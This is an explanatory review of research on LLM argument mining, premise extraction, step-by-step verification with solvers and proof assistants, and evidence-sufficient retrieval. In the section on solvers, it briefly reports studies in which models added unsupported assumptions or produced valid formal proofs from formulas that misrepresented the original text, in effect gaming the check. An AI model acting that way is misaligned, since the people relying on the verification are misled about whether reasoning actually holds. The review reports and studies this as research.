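Building an argument structure by hand is slow, even for a question as short as the one about Mill Bridge. People would like software to do it for long documents, and the research field that tries to build such software is called argument mining. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that has GPT models extract the structure in stages, with a separate prompt for each stage. They found that models asked for the whole structure at once often lose track of how distant parts of a text fit together.

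### From a text to a graph

One test argument is about thieves who fled along either a long corridor or a short one. A guard in the long corridor saw nothing. He might have been asleep, but the writer knows he is serious and well trained, and so concludes that the thieves took the short corridor.

1. Split the text. The model lists the statements that play a part in the argument, here seven, and drops the rest. Optional prompts merge statements that repeat each other and rewrite each one to make sense alone. The rewriting is imperfect, and the finished list still includes "I know him personally".
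2. Find the main conclusion, here that the thieves took the short corridor.
3. Propose links. The model names the statements that support or attack the main conclusion, then does the same for each of those statements, until it finds no more.
4. Attach any statements left over.
5. Label the links. Separate prompts sort premises into linked and convergent, and attacks into those on a statement and those on an inference. The suggestion that the guard was asleep attacks an inference. It accepts that he saw nothing but denies that this clears the long corridor.
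6. Supply unstated premises.
7. Remove any direct link between two statements that an indirect path already joins.

The graph must not contain circles, in which a statement ends up supporting itself. To prevent them, the program gives the model only statements it has not yet visited, and merges leftover statements that support each other. The resulting graph is always well-formed but can still be incorrect. If the model picks the wrong main conclusion in step 2, the real conclusion can only appear below it, with its link pointing the wrong way. Step 7 can also delete a premise's separate, direct support for a conclusion.

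### Finding, labelling and linking statements

The researchers first tested the system on 42 arguments from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini, averaging about 330 characters, and compared its graphs with Sacrini's diagrams. For this kind of task, F1 combines precision P, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

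The system found statements with 80% precision and 73% recall, for an F1 of about 76. It often merged two sentences that Sacrini had kept apart. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. In arguments where its graph and Sacrini's shared at least two statements, it got 81% of the links right.

Two raters also gave the system an average of 2.90 out of 3 for its attacks on inferences. But only eight of the 42 arguments contained any, and the system could score 3 on an argument that needed no such attacks just by not adding one. If the other 34 all scored 3, the average for those eight was about 2.5.

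Longer texts are much harder. A standard test uses 402 student essays in which people have marked the claims, the premises and the links between them. The table gives results on these essays from three groups of researchers.

| Task | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find statements, exact match | Pirozelli and colleagues | 33.0 |
| Find statements, 60% similarity is enough | Pirozelli and colleagues | about 82 |
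| Find and label statements, scored word by word | Llama 3 8B with extra training | 84.5 to 89.3 |
| Label statements that people have marked | Pirozelli and colleagues | 62.6 |
| Label statements that people have marked | Debate between models | 85.7 |
| Link statements that people have marked | Pirozelli and colleagues | 22.9 |
| Link statements that people have marked | Gemini 2.5, with some debate | 58.5 |
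| Link statements that the system found itself | Pirozelli and colleagues | 0.4 |

The Llama result comes from *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, in which Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained the model to copy out a text while inserting tags around each claim and premise. Its headline score of 89.3 is slightly above the 88.6 agreement between human annotators. But that score leaves out passages where the model's copy no longer lined up with the original, and the model failed to reproduce about 8% of the text exactly. When the researchers realigned the copies with the originals, the score fell to 84.5.

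The same approach scored only 56.2 on informal web posts, and without the extra training none of the three small models scored above 23 on any collection. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored only 21.2 at splitting web texts when its boundaries had to match the human ones exactly. But it averaged 59.7 across all the argument mining tasks when given a few solved examples.

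*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) tested linking on its own. Gemini 2.5 was given pairs of statements from the same paragraph and decided whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither. Each pair appears in both orders, so a link in the wrong direction counts as an error. For the 14% of pairs where the model's confidence was 70% or lower, two copies argued for different answers and a stronger version judged between them. F1 was 63.0 for support, 69.8 for no link and 42.7 for attack, which averages to 58.5. The stronger version scored 57.8 by itself, so the debate added little. Only 42 of the 2,407 test pairs were attacks, so the attack score is imprecise.

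Linking statements is the weakest stage. In the essays, the system built by Pirozelli and colleagues scored much lower on links than on labels, even when given the correct statements. They call finding statements the main bottleneck because scores rose sharply when they supplied the correct ones, but most of the system's own statements closely resembled the human ones and differed only in where they began or ended.

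It linked statements better in short medical abstracts, with an F1 of 51.5 when it was given the correct statements. The paper compares this with 39.7 for an earlier system, but that system had to find the statements itself, so the comparison favours the newer one.

### Choosing the missing part of an argument

Another way to test whether a model understands the links is to remove part of a structure and have the model restore it. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Argument Reasoning Tasks, a set of 112,212 multiple-choice questions built from seven existing collections. The model sees the whole argument and a piece of its structure with a gap, and picks the missing statement from five options. The wrong options come from elsewhere in the same argument.

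The 16 question types fall into four groups. Six are about serial arguments, in which one statement supports the next, and the missing part may be a premise, the final conclusion, or one or two intermediate steps. Three are about linked premises. Four are about convergent premises, including one about finding a second chain that leads to the same conclusion. Three are about divergent arguments, in which one premise supports several conclusions. The table shows F1 scores on transcripts of *Question Time*, a British political discussion programme. Blind guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

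| Model | Serial | Linked | Convergent | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 53.0 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 55.8 | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 42.5 | 45.5 | 20.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.2 | 43.4 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.0 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 |

Questions with two gaps were much harder. On the same transcripts, GPT-4o scored 65.2 when one of two linked premises was missing and 31.6 when both were. It scored 71.7 when one intermediate conclusion was missing and 8.8 when two were.

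Gemechu and colleagues conclude that language models can't understand the structure of arguments, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Some models scored close to zero on five-option questions, even with a single gap. Guessing would have scored far better, so something other than poor reasoning may have lowered the scores, such as answers in a form the marking program couldn't read. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Even among these, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 42.0 to GPT-4o's 32.2 on questions with two missing convergent premises.

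The closest 2026 evidence on a newer model comes from a simpler task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on classifying a sentence as arguing for a position on a topic such as nuclear energy, arguing against it, or doing neither. The model was right 78.0% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on a second collection where every text argued for or against. These questions involve a single sentence and a fixed topic, so they don't show how well the model links statements within a text.

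### Supplying what the writer left out

Most everyday arguments, like the one about Mill Bridge, leave out a premise they need. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example "The forecast is for rain, so you should take an umbrella." The missing premise is that people should take umbrellas when rain is forecast.

In Pirozelli and colleagues' system, the model looks at each link and writes whatever assumptions would make it work. For the argument about the thieves, it wrote five, three of which are slight rewordings of the claim that a serious, well-trained guard would not sleep on duty. Two raters gave this stage an average of 2.86 out of 3. However, the system can't supply a missing main conclusion.

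Feng and Hunter went further and checked by computer whether the conclusion follows once the premises are added. They used 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, with equal numbers of supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs. Their procedure has four steps.

1. DeepSeek V3.2 receives a premise, a claim and the correct relation between them, and writes a chain of intermediate premises.
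2. A program turns every sentence into a logical formula. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two parts, one saying that the tiger does the walking and the other that it happens in the cage.
3. A language model compares the parts and treats close matches as the same. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" are similar enough to share the letter x₁, so the premise becomes x₁ ∧ x₂ (x₁ and x₂) and the claim becomes x₁.
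4. A logic program tests whether the premises and the denial of the claim can all be true together. Here x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁ (where ¬ means "not") is impossible, so the claim follows. If the premises are instead incompatible with the claim itself, they contradict it.

Accuracy was 42.6% with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with the first four steps of a longer chain, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But the model that wrote the premises already knew the right answer, and wrote none for the unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore shows how often the logic could confirm a relation that the model already knew, which was only about half the time for the supporting and attacking pairs. It can't show how well the method would find the relation between two new statements.

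The gain may also come partly from repetition. The formulas join their parts only with "and" and "not", so a claim follows mainly when the premises contain something very like it. The researchers dropped the sixth step of each chain because it often just repeated the claim, and the earlier steps may have nearly repeated it too. Some attacking pairs are also unsuitable for this test, because Feng and Hunter count undercutting attacks as contradictions, although an undercutter can be true without the claim being false.

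### Typical errors and their signs

**Models mistake topical similarity for support.** The most common error Pietroń and colleagues found was treating a neutral sentence as an argument. One model took a remark that cocaine has medical uses, though drug cartels control its production, as support for legalising marijuana because the two shared a subject. Similarity alone can also produce a high score. On Gemechu and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o scored 90.5 on serial arguments from scientific papers, far above its other results, because those papers are so long that most of the wrong options were about something else. The sign of this error is a link whose unstated premise is very hard to write or sounds absurd once written.

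**A link may be reversed**, running from conclusion to premise, as when a graph has "V may not cross" supporting "V weighs 19 tonnes". This is easy to spot when the text contains "because" or "therefore", since the word shows which way the arrow should point. A model may also mistake an attack for support. Pietroń and colleagues found 433 cases where a model read a sentence as taking the opposite side, often because the sentence began with a word like "that" or "it" and the model didn't work out what the word referred to. Concessions caused many more errors. For example, one model classified a sentence as neutral when its speaker supported the right to bear arms but wanted to keep guns out of the wrong hands. This kind of error is visible when the graph records only the half of the sentence before "but".

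**An exception labelled as evidence.** The essay collection uses "premise" both for statements that support a claim and for those that oppose it, so a system can get every label right without telling evidence from exceptions. Only the links show the difference, and models handle attack links worst. In the Mill Bridge argument, a system might record the exemption for fire engines as direct support for "V may cross". The graph would then seem to permit the crossing even if V was not on an emergency call. A text that contains "unless", "except" or "does not apply" should normally produce at least one attack, so a graph with none needs checking.

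One of Sacrini's arguments is that beavers build complex dams without the knowledge that people needed centuries to acquire, so God must guide them. Pirozelli and colleagues' system made the argument valid by adding the premise that divine inspiration is the right explanation for any complex animal behaviour without a natural or cultural cause. The premise fairly states what the writer assumes, but it is also the weakest point in the argument. If a graph doesn't mark which premises the model added, a reader could mistake this one for something the text establishes. Feng and Hunter, in their earlier paper *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), also had the model write premises under which the claim would not follow, so a model's ability to fill a gap is not evidence that the argument is sound.

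### How far people agree

Every score in this field measures agreement with human annotators, who often disagree with each other. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Gemechu and colleagues report this value for the annotations behind their questions and treat it as an upper bound on how well a model can be expected to do. When they instead had GPT-4o write the missing statements, two trained annotators reached a κ of only 0.44 on which answers were acceptable. The annotators marked most answers wrong, usually because the model had copied or joined statements already in the argument.

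Labelling a single sentence is easier. On the sentences where GPT-5.2 scored 78.0%, κ was 0.723. Pietroń and colleagues had one annotator recheck all 442 sentences about abortion where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. The annotator found 205 of the 442 borderline, and judged the model right in 87 and wrong in the other 355. The model had classified about 2,000 sentences, so counting those 87 as correct would raise its accuracy from about 78% to 82%. The 82% is probably too high, because nobody rechecked the sentences where the model and the labels agreed, and some of those labels may be wrong.

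## Checking each link and finding what is missing

When an argument structure records which premises support each conclusion, a person, a language model or another kind of program can check each link separately instead of judging the whole argument at once. This also helps to find gaps, because when a link fails for lack of a premise, it is often clear which premise is missing.

### Testing one link

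1. Compare each premise that came from a document with that document.
2. For the earliest conclusion, copy out only the premises on its link. Hide everything else, including the final answer.
3. Ask whether those premises, if true, would be enough to establish the conclusion. Mark the step valid or invalid.
4. Do the same for each later conclusion, always after the conclusions it uses.
5. If a valid step uses a false premise, or a conclusion that already has a bad mark, change its mark to "valid but resting on an error".

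Here is a short argument with one false premise:

(1) The first president of Namibia was Hifikepunye Pohamba.
(2) Hage Geingob succeeded Pohamba.
(3) Hage Geingob succeeded the first president of Namibia.

Statement (1) is false, because the first president was Sam Nujoma. The step from (1) and (2) to (3) is still valid, because (3) would follow if both were true. Correcting the argument requires replacing (1) and redoing whatever depends on it. A conclusion can still be supported after an error like this if it has a second, independent link.

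Errors that don't affect the answer can be fixed later. *DATUM* (2026), a system for checking reasoning about places and distances, gives an example with 22 statements, only four of which connect the inputs to the conclusion. Four of the others are false, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

### Why hide the rest of the argument?

One alternative to checking each link is to show a model the whole chain and ask whether it is correct. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on six kinds of problem, mostly arithmetic, using 50 sound chains and 50 faulty ones for each kind. The model accepted 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, close to the 50% it would have scored by approving every chain.

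They then had the model write its reasoning in a format they called Natural Program. The model first numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, as in "#5 (by #1)". A program can then show the checker one step at a time, with only the premises that step cites. This raised the checker's accuracy to 69%. The checker caught 54% of the faulty chains, but it also rejected 15% of the sound ones, up from 3%.

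Much of the improvement comes from hiding irrelevant statements. When the checker was given each step with all the earlier statements, its accuracy was 57%. Including a worked example in the prompt mattered about as much. Without one, the checker scored 53% even when it was given only the cited premises.

The method did not help with joining the last letters of several words. Every step depends on all the earlier ones, so little can be hidden. It also missed misreadings of the question. One question asks how many pennies Melanie has after receiving some more, and mentions that she also has ten quarters. The model took "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The arithmetic was correct, and the checker did not detect the misreading.

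### Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains

Most models don't number their premises. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, therefore had a model recover the links from an ordinary written solution. They define the premises P of a step s as the earlier statements that are enough to verify it, with none to spare. If F is 1 when a step can be verified and 0 when it can't, then

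F(s | P) = 1
F(s | P without p) = 0, for every p in P

One way to find the premises of a reasoning step is to give the model the question and all the steps so far, and ask for all the premises at once. Another is to ask about each earlier step separately, which takes 45 queries for a chain of ten steps. In a comparison of the two, the first method needed fewer queries and usually gave better results. When asked about one earlier step at a time, models tended to include indirect premises, such as a statement used two steps earlier.

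Missing a premise does more harm than adding an unnecessary one, because a sound step can look invalid when a premise it needs is left out. With the single query, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school arithmetic problems, and 86% of those it listed were correct. On competition problems it found 90%, but only 69% of those it listed were correct. Llama 3.1 70B found 97 to 98% of the premises in both types of problem.

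The system then asks a model whether each step contains a mathematical error when judged in isolation, and whether it is consistent with its premises. A program follows the links to find steps that passed both checks but depend on a faulty step. The researchers call these accumulation errors. For comparison, the same models received the question and the whole chain so far, and had to choose a label for the current step. The table shows the results for arithmetic solutions that reached a wrong answer.

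| Model | What the checker saw | Correct steps labelled correctly | Faulty steps | Steps resting on an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole chain so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Linked premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Whole chain so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Linked premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over sound and faulty solutions, rose from 67–69% to 73–80% on four sets of problems. Giving the larger models the correct premises, instead of those they had found, made little further difference.

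The biggest gain, in the last column, comes largely from the program using the links to find inherited errors, which the model previously had to recognise itself. The column for faulty steps is a better test of whether the model judges steps more accurately, and the gains there are 14 and 7 points. Even these gains don't isolate the effect of hiding context, since the new method also splits one question into two. Ling and colleagues' comparison of full and cited premises is better evidence of that effect.

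Checking each step against only its premises can cause more false alarms. On sound solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96% of the steps correctly when given the whole chain but 78% when given only the premises. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall on those problems with the new method. The premise and error labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two researchers checked 71 of them by hand, they disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

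### Reasoning that doesn't divide neatly

Arithmetic solutions fall into clear steps, but ordinary prose often doesn't. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph of Verification* that extracting the exact premises of each sentence is unreliable in such prose. They suggest checking one paragraph at a time and supplying all the earlier paragraphs that have passed. This makes it less likely that a premise is left out, but brings back some irrelevant text.

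The two approaches work well together. If a step fails with only its linked premises, the checker can try again with every earlier statement that has passed. If the step now passes, it needed a premise that was in the text but not linked to it. If it still fails, either the reasoning is wrong or a premise is missing from the text.

Later work has extended these graphs to questions over documents. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the paragraphs that support it. A link joins two nodes if answering one requires the answer to the other. The paper treats the graph as the model's output, not as a record of its hidden reasoning. A prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instructs a model to rate its confidence in each link from 0 to 1 and to leave out any below 0.3, which gives a reviewer some idea of where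 to look first.

Stronger models still make many mistakes when they check long chains. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, tested GPT-5 on 13 reasoning traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. When GPT-5 judged each sentence directly, it found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. A system that found the premises with Mukherjee and colleagues' single query, searched the web to check factual claims and tested the logic with a solver found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The system treats a claim as an error when web sources conflict or are absent, and it rejects a step for any unstated assumption. It may suit a person who wants a short list of sentences to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically.

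### What each checker guarantees

| Checker | What a pass guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the form | The links point to real statements and no statement supports itself | It doesn't consider meaning |
| Second language model | Nothing, though a pass is some evidence | It may reject sound steps, change its verdict or fill a gap without mentioning it |
| Trained entailment classifier | Nothing, though it gives the same verdict each time | It can misjudge how two sentences relate |
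| Logic solver | The formula for the conclusion follows from the formulas for the premises | The formulas may not match the text |
| Proof assistant | There is a complete formal proof | The formulas may not match the text, and a missing proof doesn't show that the step is invalid |

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compares a second model with a simple program for checking argument graphs. The study planted errors, such as a missing field or circular support, in 112 human-annotated graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 96 to 100% of each kind of error in at least one of three tries. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6% of the correct graphs.

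The model reported errors in 14% of the correct graphs that contained an exception and 6% of the other correct graphs. It sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. The program made no such errors and took about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks first, then a solver, and using a language model only for what these can't check, such as whether a graph matches its text.

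An entailment classifier is a smaller model trained to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) combined one with GPT-4.1 mini, which picks out a relevant quotation. The classifier then compares the quotation with the claim. They tested several checkers on 181 steps from multi-hop answers. Of these steps, 59% had a gap in their evidence, so flagging steps at random would be right 59% of the time. When the classifier alone flagged a step, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1 mini alone and 71% for the combination.

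The combination scored 72.0 on F1, slightly below the score of about 74 that a checker would get by flagging every step (2 × 0.59/(0.59 + 1)). When most steps have gaps, F1 doesn't penalise false alarms enough. The share of flags that are right and the share of sound steps the checker accepts are more informative.

A solver gives a much stronger guarantee, but the sentences must first be translated into formulas. Logic-LM (2023) uses a language model for the translation and a solver for the deduction. LINC (2023) pairs a language model with a prover for first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some". Chen and colleagues' system applies this approach to individual steps in reasoning that a model has already written.

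A solver's strictness can expose missing assumptions. In a study of legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found many cases where language models judged that a conclusion followed but the solver could not confirm it, because the models had relied on an assumption that the formulas lacked. But models also added unsupported assumptions when they wrote the formulas, so a solver can accept a step that the text doesn't justify. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports the same problem with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step obeys formal rules. Models could produce valid proofs from formulas that misrepresented the original text.

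*FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation has to preserve mistakes. An invalid step should become an invalid formula. If the translator repairs the step, the checker will miss the mistake.

Researchers have tried to check the translation from English into logic itself. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to produce a reference reading of the sentence, or several if the sentence is ambiguous, and has a solver compare the model's formula with them. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, need no reference reading. They translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, turn that into logic again and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. In their tests on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the rules that failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their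 original meaning as those that passed.

A proof assistant also checks only the step it receives. In *ProofGap* (2026), a model has to prove one step of a mathematical solution, with the results of earlier steps supplied as premises. Proving every step this way doesn't show that the model could have constructed the whole solution, and checking a step wouldn't catch an error in the earlier results it uses. The checker still has to trace which steps depend on which.

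### The fire engine at Mill Bridge

Suppose a model's answer about Mill Bridge goes from "V is a fire engine" to "the limit does not apply to V". The link cites that fact and the exemption. A checker who sees only these two statements has to decide whether they are enough. In logic, with "→" for "if … then", they are

FireEngine(V)
FireEngine(x) ∧ OnCall(x) → Exempt(x), for every vehicle x

The solver looks for a situation in which both are true and Exempt(V) is false. It finds one where V is a fire engine that is not on an emergency call. This counterexample shows that the step is invalid because nothing establishes whether V is on a call. The later conclusion that V may cross follows from the exemption, given the rule that whatever no rule forbids is allowed, so that step is valid but depends on the earlier invalid one.

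The solver's result depends on the translation. If the model had written the exemption as FireEngine(x) → Exempt(x), the solver would have accepted the step. Amrollahi and colleagues' round trip could also miss this error. The shortened formula would probably be translated back into English as "the limit does not apply to fire engines", which would then be translated into the same formula, so someone has to compare the formula with the sentence on the sign.

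Naming a missing premise takes more care than noticing that one is missing. *Towards a Proof-Theoretic Analysis of Incorrect/Incomplete Proofs* (2026) looks for the weakest assumption that would restore a broken inference. Taken literally, this does not help here, because the weakest assumption that guarantees "the limit does not apply to V" is that statement itself. A useful premise has to come from a rule. A prompt in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tells a model to work back from the conclusion to a rule that could produce it, compare the rule's conditions with the known facts and write out the one that is missing. For the fire engine, the missing condition is "V is on an emergency call".

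The same kind of check can work on long texts. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) examined formal versions of 92 proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. The formal proofs used 311 assumptions that should already have been established by that point. Automated proof methods could not derive 33 of these assumptions, which the researchers marked as gaps.

### Turning the missing premise into a search

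The missing premise is a statement about a particular thing, so it makes a much better search query than the original question. Searching for "May V cross Mill Bridge?" will find pages about the bridge, but searching for "Is V on an emergency call?", with V's registration number filled in, might find the fire service's dispatch log.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, built a system called CERTIFY that searches this way. A language model splits the question into the facts it requires and records which of them must hold together. The system searches for one fact at a time, filling in names that it has already found, and links each passage to the fact it states. It then works out what follows from the known facts S by repeatedly adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all present. For the fire engine,

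S = {FireEngine(V)}
rule: FireEngine(V) and OnCall(V) together give Exempt(V)

Nothing can be added, so OnCall(V) is the next search. If the log confirms the call, the rule applies and Exempt(V) joins the set.

Recording the conditions as a group is essential. A graph with one arrow from "fire engine" to "exempt" and another from "on a call" to "exempt" looks the same whether the exemption requires both conditions or either one is enough. Zhang and Sun prove that a method that reads only such arrows will sometimes misjudge whether the evidence is sufficient.

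To test CERTIFY, Zhang and Sun took multi-hop questions and made an unanswerable copy of each by deleting a passage it needed, along with any other passage found to state the same fact. Using an open model with 8 billion parameters, CERTIFY answered only about 8% of the unanswerable copies. When the fact it named as missing could be traced, that fact was the deleted one 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for picking at random. CERTIFY was also very cautious, answering only 23% of the MuSiQue questions that did have enough evidence.

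Most of the benefit came from linking passages to individual facts. When the same language model was given all the retrieved passages and the list of required facts, it correctly decided whether to answer 53% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 49% on MuSiQue, about as accurate as always refusing. When it was given the value the system had linked to each fact, it scored 76% and 61%. CERTIFY's own rule, which needs no further call to a model, scored 79% and 60%.

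The system checks that a passage is about the right subject, because a log for a different fire engine would otherwise satisfy the search. But its approval means only that passages state every fact on its list. If the model left the emergency call off that list, the system would never search for it. Zhang and Sun's definitions also allow for facts that block a rule, but neither experiment included such facts, so the results don't show how well the method handles exceptions.

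*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that in 47% of the failed hops on MuSiQue, the search had returned a passage that looked right but lacked the needed fact. Searching again only for the hops that a checker flagged worked as well as searching again for every hop, and used half the resources.

Naming the missing premise helps only when the evidence can be found. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes evidence that no query could have found from evidence that the system never searched for. If the dispatch log is not in the collection, the search will return nothing. That doesn't show that V is not on a call, so the condition should stay marked as missing.

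## Whether explicit structures improve the answers

Checking the links in an argument one by one can show that an answer doesn't follow from its premises. It is less clear whether a model answers correctly more often when it sets out those links. Systems that build argument structures usually call the model several times and write more text than a plain chain of thought, and the extra calls and text could raise accuracy even if the links didn't help.

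### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the links, a tester would give one model the same questions, evidence and token limit under three conditions. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | What the model works from when it answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Its own chain of thought | 62% |
| Structured | Numbered statements joined by inferential links | 70% |
| Scrambled | The same statements and format, with links that join the wrong ones | 67% |

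The structured version beats chain of thought by 8 points, but the version with scrambled links beats it by 5, so only 3 points depend on the links being right. The other 5 might come from listing the facts separately, for example. Wrong links can mislead a model, which would make the right ones look more useful than they are. A fourth run, with the statements but no links, controls for this.

Scrambling has to change which statements the links join. At Mill Bridge, a scrambled structure might have V's weight supporting the exemption. Shuffling the lines is not enough, because numbered links would still join the same statements, and order has little effect on recent models' accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them as well lowered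 accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, so the wording should stay the same in every condition.

Two studies shuffled the model's written reasoning instead. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that putting the lines of a reasoning chain in random order barely reduced accuracy on hard mathematics, programming and science questions. Two of the three models got none of the mathematics questions right without a chain, so the chains clearly mattered. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that shuffling whole sentences did little harm, while shuffling individual words did much more. But a finished chain already contains the results of its steps, and a model may only need to pick them out. These results therefore show that models can find an answer in disordered reasoning, but not that they could have produced that reasoning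 without connecting its steps.

Testers should also compare the conditions question by question. In *Competence-Based Evaluation*, adding irrelevant statements changed GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong on 14.8% of questions and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Its overall score barely changed, even though 29.4% of its answers did.

### Where the early gains came from

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits reasoning into two alternating prompts. One has the model select statements from the text, and the other has it write a new statement that follows from them. Each new statement becomes part of the text, and the cycle repeats until the model can answer. The method more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ten logic tasks. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) extends this approach by restricting the selecting model to statements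 in the supplied text, so it can't invent a premise.

This was a big gain for a small model in 2022, but the method calls the model several times per question and assumes that the text contains every fact the answer needs.

*Reasoning with Graphs* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had models draw a graph of the people and things in a question, check whether the graph met the question's requirements, and extend it if not, for up to five rounds. The models then answered using the graph and the original text. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

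| Question set | Answering directly | Chain of thought | With a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 72.2% | 72.9% | 77.4% |
| MuSiQue | 61.3% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 84.9% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Family puzzles | 11.8% | 23.5% | 52.9% |
| Family puzzles with the missing relatives filled in | 88.2% | 94.1% | 100% |

In the family puzzles, the model reads a description of Alice's relatives and must answer questions such as how many cousins her sister has. Some relatives are only implied. For example, if Alice's father's brother has five nephews and nieces, and Alice and her three sisters make four, there must be a fifth child the puzzle doesn't mention directly.

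The last two rows suggest that the graph helped on these puzzles mostly because building it made the model work out which relatives were missing. Once the researchers had written the implied relatives into the text, chain of thought rose from 24% to 94%, and the graph added only 6 points. The percentages fit a set of 17 puzzles, so those 6 points are a single puzzle. Simply asking the model to list the missing relatives first might have worked as well, but the study didn't test that.

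The study by Han and colleagues also didn't match the token budgets or test a scrambled graph. On a set of law school admission questions, graphs helped little when the first one passed its check and more when the model needed several rounds. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that graphs help when much is left unstated, but the model also did the most extra work on the questions that took several rounds. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved none of the family puzzles with a graph.

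*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) used Toulmin's scheme as a checklist. The model drafts a plan of premises and conclusions, then checks it against eight questions, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical connections are valid. If at least seven answers are positive, it follows the plan and replies. Otherwise it starts again. After five attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten it replies whatever the result.

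They tried this with five models on 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and had GPT-4o mark the replies out of 10. Scores with the checklist were about 5% higher on average than with either direct answers or chain of thought. The only exception was Nemotron 51B on the reasoning questions, where it scored 7.3 with the checklist and 7.7 with chain of thought.

There are several reasons to discount that 5%. Each average covers only 20 questions, so a difference of 0.3 is 6 marks out of 200. GPT-4o marked all five models, including itself. When it took marks off for wordiness, the researchers prompted it to reconsider, which probably favoured longer replies. Chain of thought was also an unusually weak baseline here, since it scored below direct answers in six of the ten cases.

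In two of the models, drafting the plan without asking the critical questions produced nearly half of the total gain. Castagna and colleagues never saw the checklist lead a model to a reply that it wouldn't sometimes give without it. This suggests that the method mostly helps a model choose among answers it can already give, which a simpler method might also do.

### The same text with and without links

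*Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) builds graphs that link causes to effects instead of connecting entities. A model extracts links such as "susceptibility genes, triggers, diabetes" from each document. The system follows these links forwards or backwards from the terms in the question, then gives the model the best chains and their source text.

All the methods used documents that contained the answer, so search failures don't explain the differences. The MuSiQue figures measure exact matches with the expected answer. The other rows come from 25 questions about Gaucher disease, a rare inherited illness. GPT-4o scored how well each answer to these questions agreed with a reference answer.

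| Model | Questions | Text only | Text and chain of thought | Text and causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MuSiQue | 12.7 | 17.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 10.4 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
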